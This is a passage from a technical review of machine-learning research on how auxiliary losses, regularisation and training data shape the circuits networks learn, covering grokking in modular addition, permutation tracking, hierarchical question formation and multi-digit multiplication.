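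The form of the logits and the number of frequencies are more informative for comparing training methods. The number of frequencies also depends on architecture. According to the same paper, MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, about P/2 of them, but adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a few.

### Weight decay and other penalties

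Weight decay is the most common way to produce grokking on this task. In its simplest form, it is an auxiliary loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Nanda and colleagues used a variant that shrinks the weights directly at every step, with a similar effect. Weight decay contains no labels or other information about the task, unlike an intermediate target.

Without weight decay, their transformer did not generalise, and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. All the networks they examined that generalised with weight decay used some version of the trigonometric algorithm. They write that less weight decay makes grokking slower, although the epoch counts they list show the opposite.

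The clearest support for the "only speed" view comes from training on more data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 60% of the pairs, the delay vanished, and the networks still learned the trigonometric algorithm. The cosines explained at least 96% of the variance in the logits in three of the four networks. In the fourth they explained only 64%, so that network may have learned a different circuit.

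Replacing weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also led to grokking, but the circuit looked different. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the embedding was on a few frequencies. The coefficient is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies dominate. It was between 0.62 and 0.80 in the one-layer networks trained with weight decay on larger shares of the data, and between 0.19 and 0.26 in those trained with dropout. The dropout networks also tended to use more frequencies, up to nine. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have trained for long enough, or that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes. If the cause is too little training, the difference could disappear with more.

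None of their transformers generalised with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. However, in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) obtained grokking with ℓ1 in an MLP trained on 40% of the pairs for P = 97. Weight decay also worked, as did a nuclear norm penalty, which favours low-rank weight matrices (those with few independent directions). The two studies used different architectures and penalty strengths, and either difference could explain why their ℓ1 results disagree.

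Notsawo and colleagues also show how such penalties control the delay. As in the two-weight example, the network first fits the data, and the penalty then moves the weights towards a solution that it favours. The second phase takes a number of steps proportional to

1/(αβ)

where α is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. Doubling β thus roughly halves the delay, as long as the penalty is still weak enough for the network to fit the data. If the solution that the penalty favours also generalises, the result is grokking.

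The three penalties favour different solutions, and Notsawo and colleagues say that networks trained with them have "very different properties". They show that, on modular addition, the sum of squared weights can grow during ℓ1 training even as the network generalises. This shows that the weights differ, but the networks could still share a circuit.

In a simpler problem from the same paper, the choice of penalty changes which solution the model learns, and so whether it generalises at all. The task is to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Many lists fit the measurements. With a small ℓ1 penalty, the model first fits them with a wrong list and much later finds the right one. With a squared-weight penalty, it settles on a wrong list with small entries that also fits the measurements, and more training does not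 help. The ℓ1 penalty works because it favours lists with few non-zero entries, which the measurements alone do not.

### Changes to the optimiser, output function and starting weights

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that networks can grok without regularisation. It attributes the failure of unregularised networks to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. After fitting the data, a network can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits. Eventually the computer rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, and learning stops. Calculating the softmax with higher precision postpones the problem, as does replacing it with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly than the softmax's exponentials. Networks trained with StableMax generalised on the usual grokking tasks without regularisation.

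The same paper proposes a projected gradient, which removes the part of each weight update that only scales the existing weights. This changes the optimiser, whereas StableMax changes the form of the main loss, and neither adds an auxiliary loss. If rounding errors stopped Nanda and colleagues' transformer from generalising without weight decay, then weight decay may be less essential to generalisation than their experiment suggests. Held-out accuracy cannot show whether StableMax leads to the same trigonometric circuit as weight decay.

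Other methods intervene on the gradients or the starting weights:

- Grokfast, which Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Grokfast*, treats the gradients of each weight as a signal over time and amplifies the slowly varying part. They report that networks generalise more than 50 times sooner.
- *NeuralGrok* (2025) trains a small extra network to transform the gradients. The extra network learns to produce weight updates that lower the loss on a separate part of the training data.
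- *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) trains a smaller, weaker model first and uses its embedding to initialise the embedding of the larger one. The weaker model need not generalise well itself.

Knowing that a network generalises sooner doesn't tell us which circuit it ends up with. Transferred embeddings are especially interesting because they contain the circles that both the Clock and the Pizza depend on. The larger network might inherit its frequencies from the smaller one, and comparing the two models' frequencies could test this.

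*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares circuits across learning rules, using the agreement between networks that differ only in their starting weights as a baseline. The researchers kept only the strongest input frequencies in each network and counted how many it needed to recover 95% of its full test accuracy. The count was 6.7 for networks trained with backpropagation and the common optimiser Adam, and 9.3 for those trained with an alternative rule called DFC. The learning rule seems to affect how widely a network spreads its computation over frequencies, even if the underlying arithmetic is the same.

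Architectural constraints can also remove the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) constrains a network's activations to lie on a sphere. Without weight decay, these networks generalised immediately, and Fourier terms explained 63% and 48% of the variance in two sets of internal directions. With weight decay, which helps an ordinary transformer form a clean circuit, Fourier terms explained at most about 29%. A penalty's effect on the circuit can therefore depend on the architecture.

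*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out that one fast-learning version of this design changes five things at once. One of them is the starting weights, which already contain Fourier waves, so finding Fourier structure at the end of training is much less surprising. The researchers used 960 training runs to separate the effects of the design's components.

### The auxiliary modulus

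*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to an auxiliary objective with its own labels. Its networks add N numbers instead of two and give the remainder for a modulus q. This is difficult because the sum wraps round many times, about 32 on average for N = 64. To reduce the wrapping, Kikuchi and colleagues replace the usual training label, with probability r, with the remainder for a larger modulus, Kq. For K = 4, the average falls to about eight. The input numbers come from the same distribution in training and testing.

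Although each example has only one label, the average loss is

(1 − r)·L_main + r·L_aux

which is proportional to L_main + λ·L_aux with λ = r/(1 − r). The values of r that they tried, from 0.1 to 0.4, correspond to a λ between 0.11 and 0.67.

The auxiliary label also carries more information than the main one. If q = 97 and the inputs are 60, 70 and 80, the sum is 210. The main label is 16, because 210 = 2 × 97 + 16, while the auxiliary label for K = 4 is 210 itself. The main label is the remainder when the auxiliary label is divided by 97, but 16 alone is not enough to work out how many times the sum wrapped around. The auxiliary label is therefore close to an intermediate target.

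Kikuchi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that makes training easier by setting many inputs to zero. With N = 64, q = 974,269 and 100,000 training examples, 97.0% of their network's answers were within a 5% error tolerance, compared with 9.5% for the earlier method. With a million examples, the earlier method reached 93.9%. On a smaller problem, with N = 8 and q = 31, their network gave the exact answer 89.1% of the time after training on 100,000 examples, while the earlier method failed to learn.

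On these larger problems, ordinary training can stall before the network has fitted the data, so this is not accelerated grokking. The auxiliary modulus may help the network reach a solution it would not otherwise find within the available budget.

Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that the second modulus helps the network learn periodic structure, but accuracy alone cannot confirm this. The network might compute the remainder for Kq first and then reduce it to the remainder for q, or it might build two largely separate circuits. An interchange intervention on the remainder for Kq would help distinguish these possibilities. One version of the method also gives the network each input as an angle for both moduli, so a fair control would keep the extra angles and drop the auxiliary labels.

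## When two rules fit the training data, can an extra loss decide which is learned?

An extra loss can change which of two rules a network learns. The best evidence comes from two tasks. Li and colleagues trained language models to track reshuffled objects, and steered them towards one algorithm by also training them on a single yes-or-no property of the answer. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The transformers were more likely to follow the sentence's structure if they were also trained to predict the words of the statement.

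The two tracking algorithms give the same answer to every input if a network carries them out perfectly, so they differ only in how accurate they remain on long sequences. The two grammar rules give different answers for some sentences, and the training set contains no questions made from those sentences.

### Two ways to track reshuffled objects

Some of the models only merged neighbouring reshuffles (the associative algorithm), while the others computed the parity of the swaps first (the parity-associative algorithm). Suppose that three objects start in the order ABC and go through four reshuffles:

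1. Swap the first two objects, which gives BAC.
2. Move the first object to the end, which gives ACB.
3. Swap the last two objects, which gives ABC.
4. Swap the first and last objects, which gives CBA.

The associative algorithm combines the first two reshuffles into "swap the last two objects" and the other two into "move the first object to the end". It then combines these results into a single reshuffle that turns ABC into CBA.

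The parity-associative algorithm first counts the odd reshuffles. A single swap is odd, but moving the first object to the end takes two swaps, so it is even. The example has three odd reshuffles, so the final order must be an odd number of swaps away from ABC. Parity therefore narrows the six possible orders to ACB, BAC and CBA, and the rest of the algorithm has to pick out CBA. With five objects, parity cuts 120 possible orders to 60.

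A transformer can compute parity in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. The remaining information is harder to compute because, to merge it across two stretches of the sequence, a network also needs the parity of one of them. This is because changing the order of a swap and a rotation reverses the direction of the rotation. For example, moving the first object to the end and then swapping the first two turns ABC into CBA. If the swap comes first, the last object must then move to the front to give CBA. The need for parity may be one reason why the second stage works less well. Li and colleagues describe that stage as brittle and suspect that it may rely on heuristics or memorisation.

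### How the algorithms differ inside the network

Patching provides direct evidence that some models handle parity separately. Li and colleagues changed the first reshuffle of a sequence, then restored the original activations at every position up to a chosen point in one layer. When the original and altered sequences ended in orders with the same parity, both kinds of model responded alike. In deeper layers, longer stretches of activations could be restored without affecting the answer.

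When the final orders had opposite parity, associative models showed the same pattern as before, but parity-associative models did not. These compute parity at around layers 3 to 5, so restoring the start of the sequence corrected the parity of the answer only when done before those layers. Some later patches restored the other information about the order but left the parity wrong.

Probes show a matching difference. In parity-associative models, a linear probe can read the parity of the current order from the early or middle layers. At around the second layer of a three-object model, a probe for the exact order gave the right answer a probability of about one third, as expected if parity had narrowed the six orders to three. In associative models, a linear probe could read parity only at the final layer or not at all. In the last layers of the three-object parity-associative models, the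 six orders formed the corners of a triangular prism, with parity along its length and the remaining information in the triangle.

Li and colleagues also scored each attention head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd reshuffles than to even ones. With three objects, the top score was 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in an associative one. With five objects, the top scores were 83.6% and 5.9%.

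Parity-associative models first learned to get the parity right over the full training length of 100 reshuffles, and only then learned the exact orders. Associative models learned both together, tended to reach a lower loss sooner, and generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

### What changes the choice of algorithm

Without an extra loss to favor either algorithm, which one a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

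Li and colleagues first steered the choice with a separate training stage. They trained the whole model to output only the parity of the order, then switched to the full task. GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random weights then learned the parity-associative algorithm. For Pythia, this is weak evidence that the parity stage mattered, because models started from random weights already tended to learn that algorithm without it. The result for pretrained Pythia models is more informative, because they normally learn the associative algorithm but consistently learned the parity-associative one after training on parity.

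Li and colleagues also tested an auxiliary loss, which acts during training on the main task, whereas prior training changes the weights from which that task starts. They attached a linear classifier to an early layer, such as the third, and added a loss for predicting parity from that layer's activations. Models trained this way consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm. In a second version, the classifier had to output both the parity and the current reshuffle, so that the layer would not lose information needed later. These models also learned the parity-associative algorithm, but typically generalised better. Li and colleagues give no count of runs for either version.

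The parity label adds no information to the main label, because the correct order already determines its parity. This is unlike the auxiliary modulus in the previous section, whose labels showed how often a sum had wrapped round. The parity loss only requires the model to make one property of the answer available early, so its effect on the choice of algorithm can't come from extra information about the answer.

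The effect is also hard to explain as faster learning of the same algorithm. Pretrained Pythia models switched algorithms after training on parity, and models that learn the parity-associative algorithm usually converge more slowly. Although parity is a correct and relevant intermediate value, training a model to compute it early made the model more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm, which usually generalises worse.

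As a control, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the next token in sequences of random permutations, which have the same vocabulary as the task but no pattern to learn. This did not change how often the models later learned each algorithm, so an extra stage of training is not enough by itself to change which one they learn. A similar control for the auxiliary loss would attach the same classifier to the third layer but train it on random labels.

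An earlier training stage with no labels about reshuffling did change which algorithm models learned. Li and colleagues generated documents of 100 permutation tokens from a topic model, in which each document mixes four topics and each topic favours certain tokens. Models that started from random weights and first learned to predict the next token in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm. A second topic model, with different token frequencies, had the same effect. Nothing in the documents shows how to combine permutations, and it is unclear why training on them favours the associative algorithm.

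Starting with short sequences had no clear effect on which algorithm the models learned. Li and colleagues expected the parity heuristic to be less useful on short sequences, so they trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 tokens, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. All five handled 25 tokens perfectly, but when training moved on to 50, only the models with the associative algorithm already generalised to that length.

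One weakness of the steering experiments is that Li and colleagues classified the steered models after only 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing results. They compared the sequence lengths at which parity and the exact order failed. With 900,000 training sequences and batches of 128, 10,000 steps is about 1.4 passes through the data, compared with 20 in their standard training. In models without steering, however, the early accuracy pattern predicted the final algorithm.

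This test is still better evidence than a parity probe would be, because the auxiliary loss trains the model to pass the probe. The accuracy curves measure whether the orders a model outputs have the right parity. Computing parity would not help with this if the model ignored the result, so the curves suggest that the answer depends on the computed parity. They do not show how the model finds the rest of the order. Patching the steered models with pairs of sequences of the same and opposite parity would be a more direct test.

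### Two rules for forming a question

An English speaker can turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules give this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which requires the network to group the words into phrases.

The two rules turn "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives the correct one, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

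Ahuja and colleagues used a standard dataset with 100,000 training examples. In half of them, the network must turn a statement into a question, and both rules always give the correct question. In the other half, it only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements have a relative clause after the subject, such as "who doesn't sing". The test uses statements for which the two rules produce different questions, and researchers usually score only the first word of the network's answer. A network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

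Early results suggested that transformers tended to learn the linear rule. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained ten transformers on the task with a sequence-to-sequence objective, which scores only the output. The median score was 0.03%, with almost no variation between runs. The transformers also followed linear rules on tasks that involved changing the tense of a verb, inserting "not" or working out who "himself" refers to.

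However, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, showed that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule, so architecture alone could not explain the failure. On their English version of the task, small transformers trained from scratch on the task alone scored 7%. T5 and mT5, two sequence-to-sequence transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 87% and 99% after fine-tuning on the same ambiguous examples. When their pretrained weights were replaced with random ones, these models relied mainly on linear rules.

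### Adding a loss on the statement

Ahuja and colleagues noticed that an earlier success with transformers had used language modelling, in which the network predicts every token of the sequence, while the failures had used sequence-to-sequence training. They therefore compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks. Two of the objectives differ only by an extra loss.

The first example above has 21 tokens. The statement, with its full stop and a marker asking for a question, takes up tokens 1 to 11, and the question takes up tokens 12 to 21. Prefix language modelling scores only the question:

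L_output = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 12 to 21

Ordinary language modelling adds the same loss for the statement:

L_LM = L_output + L_input

where L_input is the sum for i from 1 to 11. This is an auxiliary objective with λ = 1. Nobody needs the network to predict the statement when it forms a question, because the statement is already there. The extra loss also requires no new examples, since both versions of the network read the same sequences.

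Sequence-to-sequence training uses the output loss too, but with a separate encoder for the statement, so it also changes the architecture. The two remaining objectives are narrower. In one, the network only classifies which auxiliary should come first, and in the other it fills in masked auxiliaries.

Only language modelling led to high scores on all five tasks. Over five random seeds, the average was about 76% on English questions and about 75% on changing past tense to present, with some seeds reaching 100%. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, the average was close to 100%. Networks trained with the other objectives also solved nearly all of the familiar examples, but usually did much worse on new ones. Like the transformers, a small recurrent network learned the hierarchical rule for English questions with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence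 training.

The fairest test of the extra loss is the comparison with prefix language modelling, where the result is less clear-cut. Ahuja and colleagues varied the networks' depth, width and number of attention heads. On English questions, the best prefix setting had 12 layers and averaged 60%, with three of five seeds at 100%. On German questions and passives, some prefix networks did as well as language models. For these comparisons, the network could read the statement only from left to right, as in language modelling.

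The loss on the statement therefore makes the hierarchical rule more likely, but networks can also learn it without that loss. With five seeds per setting, the difference between 60% and 76% is not strong evidence by itself, but the consistency across tasks and settings is more persuasive.

Training time is a possible confounder. Even with language modelling, the network mastered the familiar examples long before it used the hierarchical rule. Petty and Frank stopped training early, so they might have missed a late switch to that rule. Ahuja and colleagues trained on most tasks for 300,000 steps, about 24 passes through the data, and sequence-to-sequence training still failed on English questions. A far longer run could still show that the extra loss only makes the switch happen sooner.

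In the tense task, a network can score well on unfamiliar sentences without learning the hierarchical rule. Sequence-to-sequence networks did almost as well as language models at changing sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. But in this dataset the subject of the main verb is always the first noun, so a network can succeed by making the verb agree with that noun.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore measured how closely the computations in both kinds of transformer resembled those of a tree-shaped network. The language model became more tree-like during training, while the sequence-to-sequence network scored low throughout. Linear probes on the final layer identified a word's grammatical category, such as singular noun, with 99% accuracy in the language model and about 50% in the sequence-to-sequence network.

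These results suggest that the networks compute the verb differently despite their similar scores. The probe is the weaker evidence, because a language model has to predict the next word throughout the statement, so its training rewards it for representing word categories whether or not it uses them to choose the verb. The networks also had different architectures, one with four layers and the other with a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder.

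### One network can contain both rules

The question "which rule did the network learn?" may have no single answer. Ahuja and colleagues looked for parts of a trained language model that followed either rule by themselves. They froze the weights and put a gate on each of the 48 attention heads. They then trained the gates to switch off as many heads as possible while the rest of the network met one of three goals:

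- fit the ordinary training data
- give the hierarchical answer on 100 of the 10,000 test examples
- fit the training data but get those 100 examples wrong, which favours the linear rule

They applied this to a model after 15,000 training steps, when it scored 30% on the unfamiliar questions. Pruning for the ordinary training data removed roughly 80% of the heads and lowered the score to 23%. Pruning for the hierarchical rule raised the score to 100% without changing any weights. Pruning for the linear rule lowered it to 0%, while accuracy on familiar questions stayed at 100%. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so the gates alone could not have created the rules.

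The linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both were present for most of the rest of training, even as the full model came to favour the hierarchical rule. Learning a rule here seems to mean that one of two existing subnetworks gains influence over the output. Ahuja and colleagues pruned language models, so the experiment does not show whether the loss on the statement helps create the hierarchical subnetwork or only strengthens it. Pruning networks trained with the prefix objective could show which.

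Both subnetworks depended on ambiguous training data. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain. The model then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning method. Adding examples that fit only the linear rule had the reverse effect. A modest number of ordinary training examples therefore determined the learned rule more reliably than the extra loss did.

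The picture of two competing subnetworks does not fit every model. Networks with one attention head per layer scored about 70% on the unfamiliar questions, but pruning found neither subnetwork in them. They may mix the rules within a single head or use some other rule.

### Why predicting every word might help

The linear rule seems simpler if the network only has to choose which verb to move. Ahuja and colleagues argue that it loses this advantage when the network has to predict every word. The network then needs to model many relationships between words, and a grammar built from phrases can reuse the same parts for all of them.

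To test this idea, they compared grammars for a simpler task, in which the network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. They gave each grammar G a score for the training data D, based on Bayes' rule:

log p(G | D) = log p(D | G) + log p(G) + constant

The first term is higher when the grammar fits the data well, and the second is higher when the grammar is simple. A hierarchical grammar makes each verb agree with its subject, and a linear grammar makes it agree with the nearest preceding noun. For comparison, the researchers added a grammar that lists the training sentences and a "one-state" grammar that lets any type of word follow any other.

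They scored the grammars on two datasets, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun and verb. The table gives the sum of the first two terms, and a number closer to zero is better.

| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hierarchical | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of training sentences | −5,141 | −311 |
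| One-state | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the hierarchical and linear grammars fit the data about equally well, but the hierarchical one is simpler, with 38 rules instead of 63. With only 12 types, the one-state grammar is the best choice because the data are too limited to justify anything more complex.

The transformers behaved as these scores would predict. After training on the 120 types, they chose the verb form required by the hierarchical rule nearly 100% of the time. After training on the 12 types, they did so about 50% of the time, showing no preference for either rule. The ranking of the hierarchical grammar also did not change when the researchers varied how strongly the score penalised complexity.

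Ahuja and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and do not claim that transformers contain such grammars. Their test varied the training data but kept the loss the same. It supports the idea that language models tend to learn the simpler account of their data, but it does not directly test whether the loss on the statement makes the hierarchical account simpler. Testing that would require a similar calculation for a network that predicts only the output.

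### The same loss does not always lead to the same rule

Later work shows that language modelling does not guarantee the hierarchical rule. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, also trained transformers with a language-modelling loss, but their models had only about 200,000 parameters, compared with 18 million in the English-question models of Ahuja and colleagues. They also stopped training when the loss stopped improving on held-out data similar to the training data. On average, the networks gave the correct first word of a question a probability of 64.5%, a result that looks like a partial replication.

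The rest of the question was usually wrong. The networks gave the full hierarchical question an average probability of 0.5%, compared with 11.2% for the one the linear rule produces. A correct first word is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to form questions hierarchically. On a tense task in which every verb uses a form of "do", the results favored the linear rule, 85.2% to 14.5%.

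These results could arise because the networks were small or training ended early, since the hierarchical rule tends to appear late. Architecture can also affect which rule is learned, even when the loss function stays the same. DuSell and Cotterell replaced one attention layer with a stack layer, which can store unfinished phrases and return to them later. The version that could consider several analyses of a sentence at once gave the full hierarchical question an average probability of 31.8%. They also found that an optimiser with weight decay generally weakened hierarchical generalisation, although weight decay helps transformers generalise on modular addition.

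The training data can matter even more. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used the language-modelling loss throughout and changed only the statements that the network had to copy. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each dataset. None of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule for questions when the copied statements included no centre-embedded sentences, in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. The networks strongly favoured the rule when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

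Mixed data made the outcome much less predictable. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with sentences whose clauses come at the end made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With the proportions reversed, the networks settled on the linear rule. At intermediate proportions, some networks settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100%, while others kept switching between rules during training. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable in every case. An average such as 76% can therefore combine networks that follow the hierarchical rule with others that follow the linear rule or have not settled on either.

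Qin and colleagues found that what the networks learned depended on the number of different structures among the centre-embedded statements, as well as on sentence type. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the networks reliably learned the general rule. This agrees with the weaker preference that Ahuja and colleagues found after training on 12 sentence types.

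These findings suggest that the loss on the statement might help by making the network learn from information that was already in its inputs. In "The dogs who do see my walrus do wait", a network can predict the second "do" only if it links the verb to "dogs" rather than the closer noun, "walrus". The loss on the statement directly rewards this link. If the loss covers only the copied output, the network can copy the verb from the statement without learning which noun determines its form.

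Ahuja and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. When they removed the copying examples but kept the language-modelling loss, the score on English questions fell substantially. The score on the tense task stayed about the same, perhaps because its ordinary training examples already contain the relevant sentence structures.

Qin and colleagues trained all their networks with the loss on the statement, so they did not test whether centre-embedded statements would be enough without it. Training prefix models on the same mixtures, with as many seeds, would show how much of the effect comes from the loss and how much from the data.

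## Can an extra loss lead to a solution that ordinary training does not find?

In the tracking and grammar tasks, networks fit the training examples with or without the extra loss. In the multiplication task of Bai and colleagues, however, ordinary training failed even on the training examples, while adding a loss on one intermediate value led to nearly perfect accuracy.

In this case, an extra loss clearly led to a solution that ordinary training missed. But other researchers have trained transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without it by changing the number format or the choice of training examples, so whether ordinary training fails depends heavily on the set-up.

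### The running value

Long multiplication can go column by column, starting from the right. Let a₀ be the last digit of the first number, a₁ the digit before it, and so on, with b₀, b₁ and so on for the second number. For each column k:

- The column sum sₖ adds up all the products aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k.
- The running value is vₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right.
- The answer digit cₖ is the last digit of vₖ.
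- The new carry rₖ is vₖ divided by 10, rounded down.

For 12 × 34, the running values are 8, 10 and 4:

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 408.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of digit pairs, and the middle digits of the answer depend on many of them. The digit in column 3, for example, depends on four products in its own column and six in the columns to its right. The running value summarizes these products, and the network can compute both the digit and the carry from it alone.

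A network can also find the running value without passing carries along. If it has already written the digits to the right, then

vₖ = (sₖ + sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + …) − (cₖ₋₁/10 + cₖ₋₂/100 + …)

For column 2 of the example, this gives (3 + 1 + 0.08) − (0 + 0.08) = 4. The hard part is forming the right products and bringing them together. The network then only has to add them and the written digits with fixed weights.

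### Three ways to train the same network

Bai and colleagues compared three methods of training a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order so that the network wrote the units digit first.

Ordinary training gave the network only the two numbers and their product. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products, and longer training did not help. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The small network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the four digits in between. Unlike in grokking, the network never fitted even its training data.

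The second method was implicit chain of thought, in which a network trains on written steps but must answer without them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced this method, using a network that learned from the hidden states of a teacher that wrote out its steps. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers from 2% to 96%.

Bai and colleagues used a simpler version by Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. The network first learns to write the steps and then the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps include the partial products 48 and 360. Training then removes the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning. With s tokens gone, the loss is

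L = −log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

where x is the two numbers, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the steps and y is the answer. When no steps remain, this is the ordinary loss, −log P(y | x). Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass, and their network reached 100% within 13 passes.

The final stage of this method trains on the same examples as ordinary training, yet the network keeps its solution. The ordinary loss can therefore maintain a correct solution once the network has one, even though ordinary training failed to reach it from random weights.

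Implicit chain of thought is also sensitive to the details of training. Deng and colleagues found that training on seven-digit multiplication failed if they removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. In two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, only one network solved the task.

For the third method, Bai and colleagues went back to examples without steps and added a loss on the running value to the main loss:

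L_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (wₕ·oₕ,ₖ − vₖ)²

Here oₕ,ₖ is the output of attention head h at the position where the network predicts digit k. The vector wₕ turns that output into a single number, and the loss penalises that number's squared distance from the running value. The sums cover two heads in the second layer and all eight digits of the answer.

The auxiliary loss acts on the second layer's attention heads, before that layer's MLP, so its gradient trains those heads and the parts of the first layer that feed them, but not the final MLP. The final MLP has to learn from the main loss how to turn a running value into a digit. Attention heads are good at adding up information from several positions, so the auxiliary loss encourages the first layer to form products and the second to collect them.

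The network trained this way reached 99%. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards to the four middle digits that ordinary training had missed.

Like the parity label in the tracking task, the running value adds no information about the answer. The running values of unrelated products would be a suitable placebo target for the same heads.

### What the successful network does inside

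Bai and colleagues mainly compared the ordinary network with the one trained by implicit chain of thought. They altered one input digit at a time and measured how much the scores for each output digit changed. In the ordinary network, some input digits that should affect the middle of the answer had little influence on it. In the successful network, the influences matched those of long multiplication. Any network that multiplies correctly should show this match, so it is weak evidence about how the network multiplies.

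A linear probe on the second layer also predicted the running value much more accurately in the successful network. This result is more informative because implicit chain of thought never trains the network to predict a column's running value. Its written steps contain partial products and their totals, such as 48, 360 and 408, while the corresponding running values are 8, 10 and 4.

The attention patterns suggest how the network multiplies the numbers. In the first layer, each head attends from a given position to a pair of digits, one from each number, and the network can then store information about their product at that position. When the network predicts an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products it needs. These links form a tree, with the answer digit at the root and pairs of digits at the leaves.

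To predict the third digit from the right, for example, the network needs a₂·b₀, a₁·b₁ and a₀·b₂, as well as the products from the columns to the right. The first layer attends to a₂ and b₀ at the position of b₀, and to the pairs for a₁·b₁ and a₀·b₂ at the position of b₂. The second layer then attends to both positions, and to the position of the first answer digit, where the first layer has attended to the pairs for a₁·b₀ and a₀·b₁. Bai and colleagues were not certain how the network obtains a₀·b₀, a product that has little effect on this digit.

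The second layer is the last one, so later positions cannot use the running values it computes, only the digits the network has written. The network therefore cannot pass carries from column to column as the definition suggests. It has to compute each running value afresh from the stored products and the written digits, perhaps with something like the weighted sum above. The same limit applies to the network trained with the auxiliary loss. Even a target for an exact intermediate value does not determine how the network computes it.

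Bai and colleagues also studied how the network represents digits. When a first-layer head divides its attention between two digits, its output is roughly

α·A + (1 − α)·B

where A and B are vectors for the two digits and α is the share of attention on the first. Plotted for all pairs of digits, the outputs form up to ten clusters, each with the same internal arrangement as the clusters themselves. Mathematicians call such a set of sums a Minkowski sum. It identifies the pair of digits but does not multiply them, so a later step, most likely in the MLP, has to produce the product.

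In the final layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, and each group of five forms a pentagon. The ordinary network showed no obvious pattern of this kind. The prism comes from the same sort of waves that networks use for modular addition. Six such waves explained 84% of the variance in the typical direction of the digit embeddings, 95% in the weights of the last MLP and 99% in the final layer. Six waves would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers, so the embedding result is weaker than it looks, but the other two are strong.

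### Do the two successful networks use the same mechanism?

The network trained on the running value also develops an attention tree. Its first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits, much like those in the network trained with implicit chain of thought. The two methods train on different intermediate values, so the similarity suggests that the task and the architecture favour an attention tree.

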